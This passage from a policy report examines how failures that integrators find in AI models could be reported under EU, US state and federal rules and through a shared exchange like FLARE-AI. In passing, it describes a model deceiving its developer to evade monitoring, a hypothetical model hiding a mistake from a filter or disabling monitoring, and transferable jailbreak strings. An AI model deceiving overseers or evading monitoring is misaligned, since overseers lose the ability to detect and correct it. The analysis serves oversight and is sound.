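The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to covering failed tests. The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* describes it as a voluntary framework that developers can use to show they comply with the Act. Its rules on severe risks are in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues), which applies only to models with systemic risk. A developer that signs must give the AI Office a "Model Report" justifying its view that the model's risks are acceptable. The report is much like a safety case, and an integrator's adverse finding can be a reason to doubt that justification.

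Measure 7.6 requires the developer to update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" this justification. Its examples include a serious incident or near miss, a change in how products use the model, and developments that undermine the "external validity" of the developer's tests. A test has external validity if its results are a good guide to the model's behaviour elsewhere.

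Suppose a developer reports that its model refuses to help with cyberattacks. A security company then builds a product on the model, connects it to ordinary programming tools, and finds that the model will break into other people's systems when asked. Nobody has been attacked, so there is no serious incident. But the finding suggests that the developer's test does not predict how the model behaves with those tools. The developer would probably have to update its report within "a reasonable amount of time" and give the AI Office the new version within five business days of approving it.

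The wrong dose is less likely to have this effect, because the safety chapter deals with systemic risks. It names four that every signatory must consider:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- humans losing control of a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large groups or important decision-makers

Developers also have to look for other systemic risks, including risks to public health, and the chapter lists unreliable performance as a possible source. But a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Weaker models misread tables too, so the developer could reasonably conclude that a dosing error is a serious fault but not a systemic risk.

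The Code defines a "near miss" as "a situation in which a serious incident could have, but ultimately did not, materialise". If a pharmacist in a live trial spots a threefold overdose just before handing over the medicine, that is clearly a near miss. The test with 200 written questions is harder to classify. It seems not to be a near miss in the ordinary sense, because no patient was involved and the test itself could not have harmed anyone. A pilot who crashes in a flight simulator has not had a near miss either. One could still argue that the test counts, because the same answers would have harmed children if the chain had launched the product.

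Developers don't have to report each near miss separately. They must take near misses into account when they identify risks and when they decide whether their Model Report needs updating. If a serious incident occurs, they must report any patterns that are probably connected to it, which may include data on earlier near misses. The AI Office may therefore first learn about a series of near misses after a serious incident.

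### How developers learn of failures and what they pass on

Under Measure 9.1, developers must make it easier for integrators, users and others to report serious incidents to the developer or the authorities, by telling them about direct reporting channels "if available". That qualification weakens the measure, and the channels are for serious incidents, so the pharmacy chain could not insist that the developer accept its test results. However, a developer could easily use the same channel for incidents and test results.

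Measure 3.5 covers a developer's monitoring of a model after it reaches the market. Its examples include feedback from users, anonymous reporting channels, rewards for people who find faults, and frequent discussions with those affected. Developers have to take these examples into account but don't have to adopt all of them. Integrators' tests would fit among these examples but aren't on the list.

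When a serious incident occurs, the developer needs the integrator's help to explain it. The first report is due within two days of the developer learning that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm to health. The final report must analyse the root cause, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed. If the overdose happened in the pharmacy chain's product, most of that information would be in the chain's logs. Samwald and colleagues note that this information is often scattered and may disappear before anyone investigates, which is a good reason to keep records of failed tests as well. They add that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but a court could still treat the report as evidence.

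Measure 7.3 addresses selective reporting by developers. The Model Report must include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks, with at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The developer must also include any examples that materially affect its understanding of a risk, and supply more random ones if the AI Office asks. Five random examples are unlikely to include a rare failure. Developers send the full report to the AI Office and publish a summary only if necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

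### Whether a paying integrator is independent

The Code gives its strongest protections to "independent external evaluators". Measure 3.5 requires developers to give an adequate number of them free access to the developers' most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards. Developers must not retaliate against these evaluators, legally or technically, for testing a model or publishing what they find. In return, evaluators must follow certain rules, such as not deliberately putting public safety at significant risk and not using their findings to make threats.

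Evaluators also have to follow the developer's published procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities. Under that procedure, the developer can't delay or block publication for more than 30 business days, or about six weeks, after it learns of the findings. It can hold up publication longer only in exceptional cases, such as when publishing would materially increase the systemic risk. That limit is much shorter than the 90 days that security researchers commonly allow.

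To count as independent, a person or organisation must have "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer and must reach conclusions free from the developer's control. A company that pays a developer is not necessarily financially dependent on it, since the money goes to the developer. But a start-up that receives free credits or investment from the developer may well be dependent.

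Operational dependence is a bigger obstacle. A company whose only product runs on one model would have to shut down, at least temporarily, if it lost access. The pharmacy chain has tested models A and B but hasn't launched anything, so it doesn't depend on either yet. The chain will be harder to call independent once thousands of pharmacists use an assistant built on model A. An integrator is therefore most independent before launch, which is also when it makes the findings discussed here. The General Services Administration may be even more independent, because its platform offers models from several developers and can do without any one of them.

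The contract may also prevent an integrator from publishing its own conclusions if the developer's terms require permission for public statements about the relationship, as OpenAI's appear to. The Code mentions contractual safeguards as a way to protect an evaluator's independence, but an ordinary customer agreement has none.

Even a fully independent integrator would not get these protections automatically. Measure 3.5 describes evaluators who apply to the developer, which selects them under published criteria. A company that buys access and tests the model for its own product has not gone through that process. It could apply, but it would then be acting as an evaluator of systemic risks, and a dosing test probably wouldn't interest the developer for that purpose. The rule also covers only legal and technical retaliation, not the commercial retaliation that integrators have more reason to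 fear.

### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, so it does not require companies that only buy access to a model to report. Developers normally have 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, but must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

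The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. The first is accessing, altering or stealing a model's weights without authorisation, if this results in death or injury. The second is "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving certain kinds of dangerous behaviour, such as a cyberattack. The third is "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury".

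The fourth kind covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, even if no one is hurt. The behaviour must occur "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", so a developer doesn't have to report deception under this provision if it finds it in a test designed to elicit it. Without this exception, developers might avoid the tests most likely to reveal deception.

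The exception does not cover the pharmacy chain's test, because its questions were about doses and were not designed to elicit deception. If model A somehow disabled its developer's monitoring while answering them, that could be a critical safety incident. But if it deceived only the chain, for instance by hiding a mistake from the chain's filter, the provision would not apply, because it covers only deception of the developer.

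SB 53 also requires the Office of Emergency Services to accept reports from the public, so an integrator can report a critical safety incident without waiting for the developer. The report must include the reason the event qualifies, and a wrong dose in a test would not qualify.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, takes effect at the same time. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. Both laws are aimed at large developers, not at the companies that build on their models, though an auditor under the Illinois law might ask how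 a developer handles customers' complaints about its model.

A federal executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would let the government examine developers' leading models up to 30 days before release. The framework would not cover integrators' test results.

| Regime | What triggers a report | Who reports | Who receives it | Does a failed product test count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
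| AI Act, Article 73 (in practice from December 2027 or August 2028) | Serious incident involving a high-risk system | The system's provider, often an integrator | National authority, or usually the AI Office if one company makes both model and system | No, unless a real-world trial leads to a serious incident |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident involving a model with systemic risk | Developer | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No |
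| AI Act, Article 89(2) | Suspected breach of Articles 53 to 55 | Integrator, if it chooses | AI Office | Only as evidence of a breach |
| Code of Practice, Measure 7.6 (voluntary) | Grounds to doubt the developer's justification of systemic risks | Developer that has signed | AI Office | Yes, if it seriously undermines that justification |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Developer must; members of the public may | Office of Emergency Services | Almost never |
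| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 (from January 2027) | Critical safety incident in New York; Illinois has a similar law | Large developers | State authorities | Integrators have no duty to report it |

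## Who should collect the findings: developers, regulators or a shared exchange

Under the laws in force in December 2026, the pharmacy chain can largely decide whether to tell anyone about model A's 24 wrong doses. It could report them to the model's developer, to a government body, or to an exchange that forwards the report to everyone it concerns. Each option has a precedent. Makers of connected products in the EU will soon have to report faulty components to the component manufacturers. Some US government contractors report faulty parts to a government database. For AI, researchers have built an exchange that sends one report to many organisations.

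### Reporting to the developer

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security rules for software and connected devices sold in the EU. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that an integrator that assembles components into a new product and sells it under its own name is the manufacturer of the whole product. Paragraph 6 of the Act's *Article 13 Obligations of manufacturers* (2024) requires manufacturers to report any vulnerability they identify in a component to whoever makes or maintains it. They must also deal with the vulnerability in their own product and, if they have written a fix, share the code. These duties begin on 11 December 2027.

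The duty can apply before launch. One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that accompany an EU law, discusses vulnerabilities that manufacturers find while checking components during design and development, and mentions extra security tests as one way to check. But the duty covers only a component that is "integrated in the product". A company that tests a component, finds it dangerous and buys a different one probably doesn't have to report the problem, although the component's other customers would want to know about it.

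The European Commission published guidance on the Act in July 2026. It is not binding, but regulators will probably follow it. According to Addleshaw Goddard, a manufacturer does not have to report a vulnerability upstream in any of these cases:

- It can confirm that the component's maker already knows about the vulnerability.
- Nobody maintains the component any more.
- It no longer relies on the original maintainer for new versions or security fixes.

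The exception for known vulnerabilities keeps component makers from receiving many identical reports. Copying it for AI would be a mistake, because developers would lose independent replications of a failure.

The guidance also distinguishes faults in a component from faults in how a manufacturer has used it. The March draft, the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026), requires manufacturers to report only vulnerabilities that exist in the component itself, in the version they use. They do not have to report vulnerabilities that arise from combining the component with their own code or with other components. If the combination reveals something about the component that was hard to see in isolation, the Commission encourages manufacturers to report it but does not require them to. None of the changes that Addleshaw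 Goddard lists in the final version affects this distinction.

Under a similar rule for AI, the pharmacy chain would not have to report the missing table heading, because that is a fault in the product. The other 24 errors are harder to classify, because nearly all of them disappeared when the product stopped asking for one-sentence answers. One could call this a fault in the model or a behaviour that the product revealed, and a company that would rather not report it will choose whichever description lets it avoid doing so. A reporting duty for AI should therefore not depend on the integrator determining the cause. It could cover any repeatable failure that the integrator has not traced entirely to its own software.

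The Cyber Resilience Act's duty would not apply to most integrators anyway, because their models run on somebody else's computers. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the Act covers software that customers download, install or otherwise operate themselves, and generally not software that runs remotely. It usually excludes a chatbot available only through a web browser, but it covers a phone app, along with any remote processing that the app needs and that its manufacturer designed or took responsibility for.

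A model that another company designed and hosts does not fit this description well. Thomas Murray's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a briefing from a risk consultancy, notes that the final guidance distinguishes such remote processing from outside dependencies and third-party components, which the manufacturer must vet. So a company whose app calls Claude over the internet would have to check the model's security, but it is unclear whether it would have to report a vulnerability to Anthropic. If the company put an open-weight model inside the app, the model would be an ordinary component and the reporting duty should apply. The Commission may issue further guidance on how the Act relates to the AI Act, which could settle the question.

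The Act also covers only cybersecurity, so it might apply to a jailbreak but not to an AI model giving the wrong dose. Because it will cover few of the failures that integrators find, it is useful mainly as a template for a future rule.

Reporting to the developer can work well without a legal duty if the developer wants the information. In March 2023, OpenAI began a pilot with Be My Eyes, whose app connects blind people with sighted volunteers. They were building a tool that used GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that could interpret images, to describe photographs. Nearly 200 blind and partially sighted people tried it over about five months, and OpenAI described the results in GPT-4V's system card that September. Testers were concerned that the tool made basic mistakes with great confidence. One said it had told them about an item that was not on the menu.

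OpenAI reported that errors became less frequent and less severe during the pilot. Some risk remained, so Be My Eyes warned people not to rely on the tool for reading prescriptions, checking ingredients for allergens or crossing the street. The failures Be My Eyes found had reached OpenAI before the model's general release, and the public could read about them in a safety document. But OpenAI chose the partner and wrote the account. It gave no error rate from before or after the improvements, so readers could not check how much the model had improved.

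Developers do not routinely publish what they learn in this way. For its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and civil society groups, reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports to see how 13 developers document the effects of their models. The 13 include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba (Smith, *Report on foundation model impacts released*, 2026). Partnership on AI rated progress on reporting incidents and policy violations as moderate among the leading developers and limited among the rest, and concluded that the public still does not know how common harms and serious incidents are.

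The review also found that developers prioritize feedback about security risks over broader safety concerns, so the pharmacy chain's finding, which has nothing to do with security, may get less attention. Partnership on AI looked at public documents, so developers may be making good use of reports in private. But if a developer fixes a problem privately, other integrators may keep running an older version without knowing that they need to switch. Wan and colleagues suggest that major developers try to avoid especially low transparency rankings but lack incentives to be highly transparent, so these practices are unlikely to change without outside pressure.

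### Reporting to the government

The US Government-Industry Data Exchange Program is a database through which agencies and contractors warn one another about faulty parts. Contractors took part largely by choice until December 2019, when a new rule obliged some of them to report. The Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2019) sets out the rule and the government's reasons for it. Past reports had led to the removal of rivets that could have made military aircraft fail in flight, and of counterfeit electronics that would have caused a $100 million satellite failure. By their own estimates, participants had avoided more than $2.1 billion in costs since the programme began.

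*Reporting Nonconforming Items* (2024), a standard contract clause in the Federal Acquisition Regulation, requires a contractor to file a report within 60 days of learning, or having reason to suspect, that an item it bought for the government is counterfeit or is a "common item" with a major or critical defect. A critical defect is likely to endanger people or prevent an agency from doing vital work. A major defect is likely to make the item fail or greatly reduce its usefulness. A contractor's own tests can raise such a suspicion, so the clause covers failures the contractor finds before delivery.

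A common item has "multiple applications versus a single or peculiar application". A bolt that fits cranes, ships and aircraft is a common item, while a bracket designed for one satellite is not. The clause also exempts a genuine but defective item if the contractor can confirm that the organisation where the defect arose has not released the item to more than one customer. Both rules leave out defects that nobody else needs to be warned about.

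These tests would work well for AI. A foundation model is a common item almost by definition. A version that a developer trained further for one bank alone would be exempt, at least if the fault arose in that extra training. The pharmacy chain would not have to report that its search system drops table headings, because no one else uses that system.

Contractors must also read other participants' reports. The clause makes this screening part of their quality control, so that they do not use or deliver an item that someone else has already found faulty. This requirement is probably the best feature for AI to copy, because companies get useful warnings in return for the work of reporting, which makes the collective-action problem less severe. Under such a rule, a hospital about to launch a chatbot on model A would have to look for earlier reports about the model. It would find the chain's report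 and could run the 200 dosing questions on its own product.

Reports to the exchange must leave out trade secrets and confidential commercial information. The protection against lawsuits is narrow. On Defense Department contracts, a contractor is not liable for reporting counterfeit or suspected counterfeit electronic parts if it made a reasonable effort to establish that the report was factual. The contract clause behind this protection does not similarly cover reports of a genuine part that does not work, the closest equivalent to an AI model that fails a test.

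In 2014, the government first proposed a reporting duty that covered all supplies and would have produced an estimated 474,000 reports. Companies said this was too burdensome, and one respondent warned that reports about ordinary quality problems could make the exchange less effective against counterfeits. The final rule mainly covers critical items, items that must meet higher quality standards, and electronics for the Defense Department. The estimate fell to 5,166 reports, each taking about six hours.

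The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *FAR Overhaul*, a recent rewrite of the procurement rules, retains the clause. The Department of Defense's *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 46* has applied the rewritten rules to defence contracts since 1 February 2026. The rewrite also keeps an exclusion for commercial products and services bought through the government's simplified commercial procedures. Companies sell access to language models as a commercial service, so a contractor that built a federal product on Grok and found the same unsafe compliance that the General Services Administration (GSA) found would probably not have to report it.

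### Reporting to a shared exchange

Some failures affect many models. In 2023, Zou and colleagues found strings of odd-looking text that made open models comply with harmful requests. The same strings worked on several companies' closed chatbots, with varying success. A researcher who reported such a string only to OpenAI would leave other developers' models exposed. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 proposal led by Shayne Longpre, argued for shared reporting partly because flaws can transfer between models. It called for standard report forms, legal protection for good-faith testers, and a system for sending each report to everyone the flaw might affect.

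An integrator's finding may also apply to other developers' models, because developers use similar data and training methods. The pharmacy chain knows that model B rarely makes model A's dosing error, but it has not tested the models from five other developers. Each of those developers could run the 200 questions in an afternoon if it knew about them.

Longpre and colleagues designed FLARE-AI to distribute reports in this way. They began by comparing 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, run by developers, security organisations and incident databases. Only three allowed anonymous reports, and eight coordinated with other organisations after receiving a report. The forms ranged from seven to 53 fields. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors, even when a competitor's model could plausibly have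 the same vulnerability.

Between June and August 2025, they also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. People who send reports wanted a simple form, while those who receive them wanted enough detail to decide what to do. FLARE-AI tries to satisfy both groups by asking only the questions that fit the case:

1. The reporter answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Possessing such material can be a crime even for someone who wants to report it, so the system directs those reporters to the proper authorities and does not accept the report.
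2. The other two answers determine which further questions appear. Six fields are compulsory, and a reporter who wants to give more detail can fill in up to 30.
3. The software produces a report in a standard format that other organisations' computers can process.
4. The system suggests recipients, such as the developer of the affected model, other developers, security agencies and incident databases. The reporter chooses among them, or downloads the report and sends it to nobody.

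The pharmacy chain would answer no to all three opening questions. It could then send one report to the developers of models A and B and to an incident database. Without a shared form, it would have to write a separate report for each recipient.

In cybersecurity, the EU already uses one report to reach several authorities. According to Thomas Murray, a manufacturer reports an actively exploited vulnerability once, on a single platform, which sends the report to a national response team and to the EU's cybersecurity agency. The national team then shares it with its counterparts wherever the product is available. So governments can require a single form by law, although this one covers attacks that are already happening.

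FLARE-AI does not store reports centrally, which helps protect confidential material and leaves no single archive of unrepaired flaws for an attacker to steal. But nobody can count how many integrators have reported the same failure unless the recipients compare their copies. Longpre and colleagues describe FLARE-AI as a tool for coordination, not legal compliance, since it does not prepare reports for particular regulators. They have not yet measured whether it increases reporting or speeds up repairs.

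They also leave the flaws that concern integrators most, those that spread through AI supply chains, to future work. The organisations they consulted were mainly developers, universities, security and safety groups, and incident databases, and included no hospital, bank or law firm. A form that suits a security researcher may need changes for a company that depends on the developer it is reporting. The form would also need a field for the number of trials, which is not among the details that developers said they needed for a repair.

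### Comparing the three designs

| Criterion | Developer collects | Government collects | Shared exchange collects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of repair | Fastest, since only the developer can change the model | Slow if reporters have 60 days and officials then review each report | Almost as fast as direct reporting if forwarding is automatic |
| Independence | Weak, because the developer judges complaints about its own product | Better, but officials may face political pressure | Depends on who runs and pays for it |
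| Confidentiality | Few people see the report, but the developer may compete with the integrator | Law can protect trade secrets, though leaks happen | The reporter can choose recipients, but each extra copy adds risk |
| Volume of reports | Each developer handles only its own models | A broad duty could overwhelm one office | Software can sort reports, but people must still check them |
| Cost to small firms | Low with one supplier, higher with several | Firms must learn the rules and deadlines | One form for all recipients |
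| Access to denominators | Knows how many customers and requests it has, but not who ran tests | Could order a sample of firms to report every test | Knows only about the reports it receives |

A developer needs a report quickly so it can repair its model. Other integrators need a warning, and outsiders who judge the model's safety need a record that the developer does not control. One report can serve all of them because it is easy to copy. This is a strong argument for integrators filing with a shared exchange that immediately forwards each report to the developer. An integrator that already has a good relationship with the developer's engineers could still call them the same day.

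The exchange would need to do more than FLARE-AI does now. It should record and number each report so that it can link reports of the same failure without merging them. It should be able to withhold the integrator's name from the developer. A report's content may still reveal who sent it, so the integrator should remove any details the failure does not depend on before submitting it. The developer should have a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, to say whether it could reproduce the failure and what it plans to do.

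The exchange would also have to decide when to warn other integrators. In cybersecurity, people usually withhold the details of a vulnerability until a fix is ready, because publishing them helps attackers. The European Commission lets manufacturers limit detailed information about exploited vulnerabilities to the users concerned. The same caution makes sense for a jailbreak. But a pharmacy's chatbot can give a wrong dose without being attacked, so keeping that failure secret protects almost no one. The exchange should warn integrators about failures in ordinary use as soon as somebody confirms them, even if the developer has no fix yet.

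A government could reasonably run the exchange, as the United States does for faulty parts. It has stable funding and can punish companies that ignore the rules. However, governments also buy and promote AI, as the GSA did with Grok while its own staff were testing the model's safety. A single country's exchange would also miss tests that companies run elsewhere, even though the same models are sold almost everywhere.

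The weakness of an independent exchange is its funding. Developers are the obvious source, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all worked with Longpre and colleagues on FLARE-AI. Their advice probably made the form more useful, and acting on the reports requires their cooperation. But an exchange funded by three developers might hesitate to embarrass them. A regulator could set and collect a compulsory fee from all large developers, which would make it harder for any one of them to threaten the exchange's funding.

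The government would still need to find out how many tests were run in total, because neither a developer nor an exchange can do this well. A regulator could require a random sample of integrators to report every result, including passes. If it sampled 50 firms a year, the total burden would be small. The exchange could then publish these results separately from the ordinary reports, so that readers do not confuse a random sample with a collection of complaints.

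### Whether reporting should be compulsory

Reporting could be voluntary except for the random sample. Companies that choose to report are more likely to write a careful account than those that report only to satisfy a rule. The American parts exchange received useful reports for decades while participation was largely voluntary. A voluntary scheme is also easier to start, and its organisers can change the form if its questions turn out to be the wrong ones.

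But voluntary reporting is least likely to reach the companies with the strongest reasons to stay silent. An integrator that depends on one developer may fear losing early access, or may not want to help its competitors. A legal duty to report weakens both reasons, because the integrator can tell the developer that it had no choice, and it knows that its competitors must report too. A duty could also settle doubts about contracts that appear to restrict what customers say about a developer.

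The most serious objection to a duty to report failures is that companies would test less to avoid finding any. Suppose a test costs a company $10,000, is expected to prevent $15,000 worth of trouble, and has a 20% chance of revealing a reportable failure. If a report takes six hours of staff time at $100 an hour, the duty adds an expected cost of only $120 (20% of $600), and the company will still test. But if the company fears that a report would help somebody sue it, and puts that cost at $50,000, the duty adds another $10,000 to the expected cost, which is more than the $5,000 the company expected to gain from the test.

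So the paperwork is unlikely to stop many companies from testing, but the fear of lawsuits could. There is no good evidence of how large the effect would be for AI. The Cyber Resilience Act's upstream duty has not begun, and the Federal Register contains forecasts of the American rule's burden but no measurements of how much contractors tested before and after it.

Both precedents reduce the problem by combining reporting with a separate duty to test. Orrick notes that the Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to test their products regularly throughout the support period and to update the tests as new threats appear. The American rule builds on inspection systems that government contractors must already have. One respondent to the 2014 proposal pointed out that commercial suppliers might not have such systems, and the final rule exempted commercial items.

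Many AI integrators are in the same position as those commercial suppliers. No general law requires them to test, and some rely on informal trials. If they had to report failures, they could avoid the duty by testing less. Lawmakers should require reports only where they also require tests, for example from providers of high-risk systems once the AI Act's rules for those systems apply. The duty should also begin when a company has reason to suspect a failure, as it does under the American clause. A company that learned of a problem from a customer or supplier would then have to report it even if it had avoided testing.

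Stronger protection against lawsuits would also help. The American protection for reporting counterfeit electronics could extend to any accurate report of a failed test, so that nobody could sue a company for making the report or use it as an admission of fault. The protection should not cover a company that launches the product without fixing the problem. Otherwise, a company could report a dangerous fault, do nothing about it, and be safer from lawsuits than one that had never tested.

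The duty should also be narrow, or AI developers and regulators would face the flood of reports that the US government avoided by cutting its proposal. It could be limited to failures that meet four conditions:

- More than one customer uses the model.
- The failure could seriously harm somebody.
- It recurs when the integrator repeats the test.
- The integrator is developing a product that the law requires it to test.

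Model A's wrong doses meet the first three conditions, but whether they meet the last condition would depend on how the law classified the chain's assistant. Nabla's experiment with GPT-3 would not have met the last condition, because Nabla was not developing a product. Answers that only embarrassed the government would not have met the second condition, so the GOV.UK Chat team would not have had to report them. Companies could still report such failures voluntarily on the same form.

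A regulator could use the random sample to check whether the duty was discouraging tests. Starting before the duty took effect, it would ask the sampled companies how many tests they had run in the previous year. If the number fell sharply afterwards among companies with the duty, but not among similar companies without it, the regulator should strengthen the legal shield or narrow the duty.
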